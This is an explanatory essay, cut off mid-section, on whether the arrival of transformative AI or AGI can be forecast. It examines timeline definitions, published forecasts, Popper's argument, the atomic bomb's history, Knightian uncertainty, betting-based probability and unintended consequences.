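# Whether the arrival of transformative AI can be predicted

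## What a timeline forecast says, and four ways to doubt it

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated threshold. People usually shorten it to a single year, as in "human-level AI by 2030", but a complete timeline assigns a probability to every year. AI researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters publish timelines, and governments, funders and people choosing careers act on them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, a US research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that expert forecasts had moved within five years from around mid-century toward the near term. Critics object that nobody can foresee an invention, let alone what people will do with it. Whether they are right depends largely on which claim they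 are denying.

### What forecasters are trying to date

Most timelines concern either transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. AGI would match or exceed people at most or all cognitive work. A forecaster could expect many years between the two, because AGI is defined by its abilities rather than its effects on the world.

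Neither "transformative AI" nor "AGI" has a fixed meaning. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, later writers often redefined it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* cites OpenAI's definition of AGI: a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Nobody has settled which work counts, or how much of it is "most". Other definitions compare the system with a typical worker or with the best expert in each field. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable by adapting the tests psychologists use on people, across ten areas of cognition. On their scale, GPT-4 was 27% of the way to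 AGI and GPT-5 was 57%.

These choices can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median for a similar-sounding milestone, the full automation of labour, was 2116.

Some of the confusion also comes from treating different stages of AI's arrival as one event. An ability can exist inside one company, then spread into ordinary products and workplaces, and only later affect productivity or employment. Sarma and colleagues distinguish these stages, and point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two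 months, so the old delays are a poor guide to the length of the new ones.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a vague threshold doesn't make the forecast worthless. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see that their route runs through the cloud, so they sensibly pack ropes. Once inside, they can't agree on the step at which they entered, though later they will all agree that they have come out above it.

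By Ord's account the mist around AGI's arrival had already begun, and events later in the year support this. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, who called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, left out these hedges. Ord's defence of vague terms therefore works better for distant forecasts than for near ones. A year or two of uncertainty about when AGI arrives hardly matters to someone who expects it around 2045, but it is at least as long as the entire wait predicted by someone who expects AGI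 next year.

### Reading one distribution

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, publishes unusually complete timeline forecasts. Forethought reproduces his early 2026 probability distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Four of its features are worth understanding.

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2028, but the chance that such AI arrives by then is only 27%. Kokotajlo gives even odds that it arrives by 2030, the median. The 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

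The curve peaks before its median because arrival can't come earlier than the present but could be delayed indefinitely. The early probability is therefore concentrated in a few years, while the late probability is spread over decades. Nearly every published timeline has this shape.

No single year summarizes the forecast well. 2028 is the most likely year, but Kokotajlo puts a 73% chance on the AI in question not having arrived by the end of it. 2030 is more defensible, but Ord argues that almost anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean something like three to five, when the forecaster puts a 10% chance on arrival within a year and another 10% on a wait of more than 25. Only about 23% of the probability falls between the end of 2028 and the median date. Ord suggests that a clever policymaker, after hearing the distribution explained, would reply that the forecaster has no idea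 when it will happen, which Ord accepts as a fair if slightly harsh summary.

Dividing the distribution by US presidential terms makes the loss clearer. Ord finds a 28% chance for the term that ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be planning for an outcome that Kokotajlo considers less likely than not. Ord calls the event transformative AI, though Kokotajlo's threshold is defined by AI's abilities rather than its effects.

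If no such AI exists by January 2029, the 28% drops out and the remaining probabilities are rescaled. The chance for the following term then rises from 35% to 35/72, or about 49%, assuming nothing else has been learned. This would not refute Kokotajlo, since the distribution gave that outcome a 72% chance, but people who had heard only "2028" would think it did. Ord expects a similar misunderstanding in 2027, because so many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when it was meant as an illustration. Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs had once been 2027, but it had already moved later by the time *AI 2027* was being written.

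### What forecasters say at the end of 2026

Few public forecasts come with a probability distribution, and some also lack a definition of what they predict. The choice of definition can shift a forecast by years. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a December 2025 interview in which Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He defined this as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

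Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system trained on nothing later than 1911 can derive general relativity. In October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years. According to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), his forecast in June had been three to five years, give or take a year, though Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about the earlier figures.

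Hassabis expects AGI earlier than Legg does when their forecasts are compared on roughly the same threshold. Legg gives even odds by 2028, but for a lower threshold. Hassabis's AGI resembles Legg's full AGI, which Legg estimated in December 2025 would come in the early 2030s.

*State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich (2026), surveys a year of AI research, business and politics and grades the previous year's predictions. One new prediction, on the page *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026), reads in full "AGI 2027." *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to grade that prediction, concludes that nobody will, because at the end of 2027 some people will say AGI is here, others will say it is far off, and neither side will be able to prove the other wrong. Lee still sees a certain honesty in leaving AGI undefined, since choosing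 a definition largely means choosing the date. That seems generous, because a forecaster who leaves the term undefined can't be proved wrong.

The table sets these statements beside three others, to show the spread.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Threshold | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 50% by 2028, stated in December 2025 | Minimal AGI: handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | The Decoder |
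| Demis Hassabis | Two to three years from October 2026, with no probability | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Kanchwala |
| State of AI Report 2026 | "AGI 2027." | No definition | State of AI Report |
| AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland), April 2026 | Automated Coder: a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Lee |
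| Toby Ord | Median of 2038 | Transformative AI: doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong | Forethought |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey | Medians of 2050 (experts, assuming AGI comes before 2100) and 2047 (superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) | AGI: beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Lee |

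The dates in the table differ by more than twenty years, but hardly any two rows concern the same event. Better definitions would not close the gap entirely. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions when they use the same definition.

### Four different doubts

All of these forecasts cover only the arrival of the technology. A technology's first-order consequences are its direct effects, such as the car letting people travel further in less time. Higher-order consequences are the responses of people, firms and governments, and the further responses these cause. Once workers could drive to their jobs, builders put up suburbs and shops followed. Once enough voters lived in suburbs, politicians had to care about road building, petrol prices and what neighbours might build. Predicting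 the car's arrival, even to the year, would not have been enough to predict these political changes.

With that distinction in hand, "AI timelines are unpredictable" turns out to cover four separate claims:

1. Nobody can predict the date at which AI will reach a given capability.
2. Nobody can predict the consequences, above all the higher-order ones.
3. Probabilities for either are meaningless.
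4. Fixed time frames, meaning a single named year or deadline in place of a distribution, are futile.

People tend to argue for one of these doubts and then assume the rest, but someone can consistently accept some and reject others. Ord, for example, writes that no one knows when transformative AI will come and warns against planning around a single year. In the same essay he publishes a probability distribution with a median, which suggests he thinks such probabilities are meaningful.

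Assessing doubts about the date requires comparing past forecasts with what happened and checking whether the trends behind today's models hold up. These doubts come in degrees, since a date that nobody can predict to the year may still be predictable to the decade. Doubts about consequences need evidence about how well people foresaw the effects of earlier technologies and how closely detailed scenarios of an AI future have matched events. Even a perfect record of predicting dates would not show that people can predict consequences. Whether fixed time frames are futile is a practical question about how plans built around a year compare with other plans. Not knowing the date does not automatically make fixed time frames futile, since a deadline can get people to finish their work even if none of them believes in it.

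The claim that the probabilities mean nothing is the hardest to test. Missed dates can't establish it, because a meaningful probability can still be badly wrong. The usual check on probabilities is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a thousand days, it should rain on about 700 of them. Whether it rains on any one of those days is almost no evidence of how well calibrated the forecaster is.

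On any one definition, AGI can arrive only once, so there is only one arrival to test forecasts against. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that it will arrive in the present presidential term. If a rival gave it 10%, AGI's arrival in that term would favour Kokotajlo by 2.8 to 1 (28 to 10), and its failure to arrive would favour the rival by 1.25 to 1 (90 to 72). Neither result would justify much confidence that one of them is the better forecaster, and they would have to wait until 2029 for even that much evidence, assuming everyone could then agree on whether AGI had arrived.

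Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, since even experts on AI have no track record of predicting when AGI will arrive. Researchers can get around this by scoring the same people on many smaller questions that resolve within months, such as next year's benchmark results. This measures their calibration, but it bears on AGI only if skill at the small questions carries over to the large one, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that it necessarily does.

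## Arguments that inventions cannot be foreseen or given probabilities

Two of the philosophical doubts about AI timelines don't depend on forecasters' track records. One is that nobody can predict when something will be invented, because that would require already knowing how to make it. The other is that there is no basis for assigning a probability to something that can happen only once, such as AGI's arrival. If either is right, there is little point in scoring forecasts or inspecting models.

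### Popper and future knowledge

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, made the best-known argument of the first kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories, Marxism above all, that claim to have found laws of historical development and deduce society's next stage from them. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces the argument from Popper's preface, which has five steps:

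1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So the historicist's basic aim is misconceived.

Only the first two are premises, and few people would dispute the first. Popper's defence of the second is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had fully understood the internet, it would have been part of what people knew in 1957. Popper admitted that this fell short of a logical proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he offered a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine working out in full what it will conclude next year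 has to go through the same steps that would lead it to that conclusion, so it gets there no sooner.

According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the second premise is true only because of how Popper defines his terms. By "future knowledge" he means things that people will know later and don't know now, so nobody can know them now. Similarly, a professor could tell a class that they don't know the answers to the exam questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Whether the future holds large surprises is a matter of evidence, and the evidence that it does is very good. But an argument that rests on history also has to count any cases where people predicted well.

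Even if Popper's premise is right, it rules out only knowing the content of a discovery early, not estimating its date. Mathematicians can bet on whether somebody will prove a conjecture within ten years without having the proof, by considering how quickly similar problems have been solved and how many people are working on this one. The result in *The Open Universe* doesn't rule out estimating dates either. A computer can't give the output of a long calculation before doing it, but it can often estimate when it will finish from how far it has got, as progress bars do, though these estimates can be very inaccurate.

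Popper's argument is narrower than people sometimes assume. He wrote that it refutes historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences the developments in question. It still applies to AI forecasts, because AI development is a very clear case of growing knowledge. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains a distinction of his that is more useful to forecasters, between conditional predictions ("if X takes place, Y will take place") and unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system, unlike society, is isolated and repetitive, so they know the conditions will hold.

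"AGI by 2030" looks like a prophecy, but most forecasters would presumably accept a conditional version, in which AGI arrives by 2030 if spending, computing power and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. Popper's objection then applies to the assumption that these trends will continue. A scientific law holds everywhere, whereas a trend only records what happened under particular conditions and may stop when they change. Popper didn't deny that trends exist or that watching them is useful in practice, but he thought they couldn't support the kind of certainty that Marxists claimed. A forecaster who gives AGI a 28% chance in some period isn't claiming such certainty.

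### From Szilard's street corner to a date

How well anyone can predict when an invention will arrive depends on how much of the necessary knowledge is still missing. The atomic bomb is a good example because people wrote down estimates at several stages.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use the example of the atomic bomb to explain why they give no date for such AI. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have told it that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some things about the future are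 easy to predict, but that the exact timing of a technology is hard to predict.

Szilard's original idea was vaguer still. In London in 1933, it occurred to him that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* quotes his recollection that he did not see "just how one would go about finding such an element". Any date he gave then would have depended on a guess about whether the element existed. Even after the discovery of uranium fission, the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed the idea of a chain reaction with the word "Nuts!", a mistake that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. By Szilard's account, when a colleague pressed Fermi for a number, he put the chance at about ten percent.

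By 1941 physicists could make much better predictions. The MAUD Committee (1941), a group of British scientists, reported that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, provided that no major and entirely unforeseen difficulty arose. They expected the firing mechanism to add no delay. In the United States, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* described the first military use as scattering radioactive material over enemy territory. It estimated that this would be possible no sooner than twelve months after the first chain reaction, and so not before 1943. The twelve-month estimate is conditional on a chain reaction, and Popper allowed predictions of this form. That October the science administrator Vannevar Bush gave President Roosevelt the British estimate of about two years and warned him that the case was not proved, according to the Department of Energy's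 *Making of the Met Lab*.

The first atomic bomb test took place on 16 July 1945 (The Columbian, 2022). The MAUD Committee had expected a wait of about two and a half years from July 1941, but it took four. That was about 60% longer than expected, which is a serious error in wartime planning but far from total ignorance.

Near the end, the estimates became precise. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, written on 23 April, expected a uranium bomb by about 1 August and a test of the plutonium design in early July. The test came in the middle of July, and the uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. But Groves also reported that scientific difficulties had ended earlier hopes of having the plutonium bomb by late spring. He explained that because the project didn't know which method of making the explosive would work, it went ahead in December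 1942 with three major plants using different methods. It expected at least one method to fail, but none did.

The Szilard example supports a weaker claim than "you can't time inventions". Nobody could date the bomb in 1933, and Szilard couldn't have done so in 1939 either, but in 1941 a committee's estimate was within a factor of two. The example also comes from a project that succeeded and had almost unlimited money. Equally confident predictions of inventions that never came are less well remembered.

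It is unclear which of these stages AI most resembles. Forecasters differ mainly on this question, and Popper's argument can't settle it. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* describes a "conceptual AGI" view, on which the first AGI will combine a set of significant ideas about intelligence. One such idea is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors. On this view, great thinkers have to find the ideas largely in sequence, because many depend on earlier ones. *Views on when AGI comes* also tentatively suggests that humanity doesn't yet have enough of them. If that is correct, AI forecasters are closer to Szilard at the traffic light, and Popper's argument is a serious objection to their forecasts. If more computing power and better engineering of existing methods are enough, forecasters are in the position of the MAUD Committee or later.

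### "You can't time things like this"

*Against AGI Timelines* argues from the history of technology, whereas Popper argued from logic. Its author summarized it as "The history of technology development shows that you can't time things like this." The essay mentions earlier periods of excitement about AI. It also acknowledges that some early writers on spaceflight made accurate predictions, but notes that they produced many designs that nobody has built. A reader at the time would have had trouble knowing which to believe.

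Readers responded differently on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI discuss forecasting. One mostly agreed with the essay, but thought it healthy to express beliefs as probabilities even with very little evidence. On this view, someone who gives AGI more than an 80% chance of arriving within ten years isn't automatically overconfident, because there is no default distribution that they would need special confidence to reject. The commenter also noted that the essay describes the arguments for long and short timelines as equally sketchy.

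Another reader rejected the historical parallels, arguing that earlier AI enthusiasts had no robust systems in public use, detailed comparisons with human performance, long record of gains or very large budgets. The reader added that the unbuilt spacecraft would have cost as much as a superpower's entire annual output and returned nothing, and that people knew this at the time. The spaceflight point is a good one, since it means that some of the failed predictions were recognisable in advance. But the same reader also claimed that the remaining distance to AGI "cannot be far", which is the kind of certainty the essay criticised.

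A third reply suggested that the essay has the wrong title, because it argues solidly against certainty but doesn't argue against trying to make predictions. That seems right, since a history full of missed dates is a reason to use wide probability distributions. It would be a reason to give no distribution only if the misses showed no pattern at all, and showing that would require counting them.

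Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, says that there is no good argument for when AGI might arrive, and that publishing a probability distribution doesn't solve this problem. A distribution only expresses a view, which still needs reasons. This is correct, and it applies to any precise-looking curve presented without an explanation of where it came from.

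Landau-Taylor is less careful with his own view. He thinks that institutions go through long cycles of health and decay, and that superintelligence, if it comes at all, could as easily arrive in a much later cycle, even the twentieth from now, as in the present one. Spreading expectations evenly over twenty cycles implies that AGI probably isn't coming soon, and that timeline needs reasons as much as any other. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader, who personally expects AGI relatively late, complained of an asymmetric burden of proof. Another compared AGI to an asteroid, since it makes sense to build defences without knowing that one will hit within the year.

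Yudkowsky and Soares argue that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far away. They cite a 1903 *New York Times* article that put the flying machine one to ten million years off, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. Yudkowsky had earlier criticized Biological Anchors, a quantitative model of when AGI will arrive, for treating the date as more knowable than he thought it was.

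### Steady progress

Some technologies improve steadily enough for people to extrapolate. *Some examples of technology timelines*, a brief survey meant to clarify its author's thinking about AGI, lists weather forecasting, speech recognition and machine translation among the technologies that kept getting better for a long time. Progress in weather forecasting is unusually well measured. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in *Nature* in 2015 that forecasts had gained roughly a day of useful range per decade over the previous forty years. A meteorologist in 1975 could have come close to predicting those gains by extrapolating in a straight line, despite being unable to describe the satellites, computers and mathematical methods they would depend on.

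Gordon Moore did something like this for computer chips in 1965. The most complex chips then had around 60 components, and the number had been doubling every year. Moore assumed it would keep doubling for another ten years, increasing about a thousandfold to some 65,000 components by 1975. By his own later account, the industry managed nine of the ten doublings. Moore had predicted a result of future knowledge without having any of that knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the strong reading of Popper's second premise.

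The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky was in the opposite position to Moore. He knew a good deal about the invention but nothing about when it would arrive. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites his 1903 argument for space rockets in reply to the objection that the future is too uncertain to think about. Tsiolkovsky showed that the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass over its final mass. Orbit requires about 8 kilometres per second. With exhaust at 4 kilometres per second, the logarithm has to be 2, so the rocket must start out about 7.4 times as heavy as it ends up, ignoring gravity and air resistance, which is demanding but possible. The equation could not be used to predict when anyone would build the rocket, and the first satellite went up in 1957, 54 years later.

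Extrapolation has two weaknesses that these successes hide. First, people pick out the smooth curves afterwards. The same survey of technologies also considers the possibility that AGI will turn out like flying cars, which are possible in principle but never arrive in practice, or like perpetual motion machines, which are impossible. Second, a smooth curve can be used to predict when a technology will reach a certain score, but people usually want to know when it will be good enough to matter. The survey quotes someone who remembers weather forecasts as "comedy material" and can't work out when that changed.

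### Knight, Keynes and events without odds

Even if people can sometimes estimate dates, perhaps they shouldn't attach probabilities to them. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where people can measure the odds, either from symmetry, as with dice, or by counting similar cases. In one of his examples, a champagne producer can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what proportion will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for everything else, such as whether an unusual business venture will succeed, where there are no similar cases to count. Knight thought that entrepreneurs earn profits by bearing uncertainty, since nobody can insure them against it.

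John Maynard Keynes made the point in a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*. He contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability on such matters and that "we simply do not know." The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that AI's consequences are radically uncertain in much the same way.

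AGI looks like a clear case of Knightian uncertainty, because there are no previous AGIs to count. A forecaster can use other data instead, such as how long other ambitious research goals took. But flight, nuclear fusion and machine translation would each give a different estimate, and statistics can't be used to determine which of them AGI resembles. The champagne producer also has to judge that this year's bottles are like last year's, so the difference is one of degree, but it is very large because the producer has a cellar full of bottles and the forecaster has a single AGI to predict.

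Knight and Keynes both thought that people still had to make judgments about events whose probabilities they could not calculate. Knight described businessmen as forming an estimate and then judging how far to trust it. Keynes accepted that the need to act forces people to behave as though they had calculated the probabilities. Supporters of assigning probabilities to unique events begin their argument from Keynes's concession.

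### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote the classic version of their argument in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently. Both treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, which shows in that person's choices. This Bayesian view of probability doesn't require a population of similar events.

The argument begins by using betting prices to measure probabilities. A ticket might pay $100 if AGI, on an agreed definition, arrives before 2030. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at $30, their probability is 30%. People who dislike gambling can instead choose between winning a prize if AGI arrives before 2030 and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. Their probability is the percentage of red balls at which they have no preference.

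The prices must also be consistent with each other. Suppose the same person prices the ticket at $30, and prices the opposite ticket, which pays $100 if AGI does not arrive before 2030, at $60. Someone else can buy both from them for $90. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the seller loses $10 whatever happens. If the prices were $50 and $60, a trader could sell the person both tickets for $110, and the person would again lose $10. They avoid a certain loss only if the two prices add up to $100. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Similar sets of bets produce the other rules of probability.

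People who decline to give a probability still have to decide how to act. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrives before 2030 and would be useless otherwise. A government that decides by expected cost and rejects the precaution is acting as if the probability were below 10%, even if no official has stated a number.

This is a good answer to the claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless, but it does much less to show whether those probabilities are any good. One person can give AGI before 2030 a probability of 1% and another 99%, and both can avoid every Dutch book. Real decisions also don't usually reveal a precise number. The government's refusal shows only that it acts as if the figure were under 10%.

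Bets can also understate how likely someone thinks AGI is, because money might be worth much less to them after it arrives. In the comments on *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a reader offers to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Someone with a short timeline could reasonably refuse for this reason. If they give AGI a 50% chance but expect a dollar afterwards to be worth a tenth as much to them, a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives is worth only $5 to them today (50% × 10% × $100). An observer who read that price as a probability would conclude that they gave AGI a 5% chance.

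### Ignorance doesn't supply a number

Since consistency allows almost any probability, people who feel they know nothing often turn to the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one. The principle works for a die because the six faces are an obvious set of possibilities, but there is no obvious set to use for the date of an invention.

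Spreading probability evenly over the possibilities gives different answers depending on how they are divided. For AGI before 2030, as seen from December 2026, equal weight on its arriving or not arriving by then gives 50%. Giving each of the next ten decades a 10% chance yields 3%, because the three years before 2030 are three tenths of the first decade. Treating a wait of one to ten years as just as likely as a wait of ten to a hundred, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, gives about 24%.

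| What gets equal weight | Chance of AGI before 2030 |
|---|---|
| "Before 2030" and "not before 2030" | 50% |
| Each of the next ten decades | 3% |
| Each equal proportional increase in the wait, from 1 to 100 years | 24% |

All three people claim to know nothing, and each reasons consistently. Keynes, who named the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), had already noticed the problem. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, the principle gives a 50% chance that it is red, but also a 50% chance that it is black and a 50% chance that it is blue. He proposed applying the principle only to alternatives that don't divide into further alternatives of the same kind, but a stretch of time can always be divided into shorter ones.

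This is why the LessWrong commenter was right that there is no default timeline. It also counts against critics who treat "not soon" as the neutral answer. Evidence can eventually bring the estimates of people with different starting points closer together, but it may have to be strong. To move from 3% to 50%, someone would need evidence that is about 32 times more likely if AGI is coming before 2030 than if it isn't. If the evidence were only 16 times more likely, they would reach about 33%, and the person who started at 50% would reach about 94%.

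### Giving a range instead

A person can also hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one or none. The betting argument assumed that people have one price at which they will either buy or sell. Someone could instead agree to buy the AGI ticket for $3 or less, sell it for $50 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Their belief is a range from 3% to 50%, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. Peter Walley worked out a full theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

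A range seems a more honest report of what most people know about AGI, but it is harder to use in a decision. For the $1 billion precaution, the break-even probability was 10%, which falls inside the range. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $0.3 billion at one end and $5 billion at the other. One possible rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost at its least favourable probability. This favours paying, because a certain cost of $1 billion is better than an expected $5 billion. But then only the 50% end of the range affects the decision, and the person might as well have said 50%. Another rule permits any option that is best on at least one probability in the range. That permits both paying and not paying, so the government still has no basis for choosing between them.

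Using a range of probabilities can also lead people to turn down free money. The philosopher Adam Elga made this argument in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), and it also applies to AGI, here with slightly different numbers. The first bet loses $60 if AGI arrives before 2030 and wins $50 if it doesn't. The second wins $65 if AGI arrives by then and loses $45 if it doesn't. Together they earn $5 whatever happens. But someone with a range of 3% to 50% who judges each bet by its least favourable probability will refuse both, because the first loses $5 on average at 50% and the second loses about $42 on average at 3%. Defenders of ranges can answer that a sensible person who expects both offers would treat them as a package. But people tend to make real decisions about AI one at a time, often in different departments.

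Learning from evidence is also awkward with a range of probabilities. Suppose someone with the 3% to 50% range sees evidence that is ten times more likely if AGI is coming before 2030 than if it isn't. Updating both ends gives 24% to 91%, a wider range. Someone who avoided any commitment by starting with every probability between 0 and 100% would still have that whole range after any finite amount of such evidence. To learn anything, they must rule out some probabilities at the start, and they need reasons for doing so. Ranges are still useful for showing which decisions depend on the disagreement. If the precaution cost $0.2 billion, it would be worth buying at any probability of 3% or more, so the decision wouldn't require settling the date.

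### Limits that need measuring

An argument without data can show that a forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent, that "nobody knows when" doesn't imply "not for a long time", and that nobody can know the details of a missing idea before someone has it. It can't establish how many ideas AI still needs, or whether the next few years will be more like Moore's decade or the long wait for flying cars.

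Even a claim about how unpredictable something is usually needs measurements to support it. Meteorologists think that detailed weather forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks. Edward Lorenz showed mathematically that tiny errors in the starting conditions can grow until they ruin a forecast, but researchers also had to estimate how fast errors grow in the atmosphere to get the two-week limit. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Finding one would require studying how quickly technology forecasts become less accurate as they extend further ahead.

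## Why the consequences of consequences resist modelling

After a few rounds of responses to a new technology, the world may not resemble anyone's model of it. Sociologists and historians of technology made this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Critics now use it against forecasts of AI's effects, and sometimes against forecasts of its arrival.

### From Merton to Cowen

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* describes as the first and most complete analysis of the subject. Merton gave five reasons why actions have unexpected results. People may not know the relevant facts, or they may reason badly, for example by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the intended result so much that they don't look for others, which he called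 the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may act on values that discourage them from weighing consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change the behaviour it describes.

Some of these problems have remedies. A government that overlooks side effects because it badly wants a policy could ask someone less committed to look for them. Ignorance is harder to remedy because some of the relevant facts don't exist yet when people have to act.

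The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), described how much can remain unknown about an invention even after it works. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser because its patent department thought light waves had never mattered to communications. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. In 1988 the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which sent laser light through glass, could carry 40,000, and cables laid in the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

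The patent department's mistake is understandable, because the glass fibres of the early 1960s were too crude for telephone calls. Rosenberg is similarly forgiving of Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, who saw little market for computers in the late 1940s. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, filled a huge room and had 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes. Watson may have been roughly right about the demand for such machines, but he didn't foresee how small, cheap and reliable their successors would be.

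In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Tyler Cowen compares AI with the printing press and fossil fuels. He writes that nobody at the start of either era had much idea of the changes to come. He credits the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also connects it with Europe's wars of religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He argues that people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of such technologies, but cannot predict even the medium-term ones. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely.

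These histories show that people were often surprised. Whether AI forecasters must be surprised too depends on why the earlier predictions failed, and some of the several possible reasons are worse for AI forecasting than others.

### Errors multiply along a chain

An economist who wants to know how many clerical jobs AI will eliminate in a country might multiply the number of clerical workers by four estimates: the share of tasks AI can do, the share of employers who adopt it, the share of working time it saves on those tasks, and the share of the saved time that employers use to cut jobs instead of producing more. The result might be 50,000 jobs, but each of the four estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

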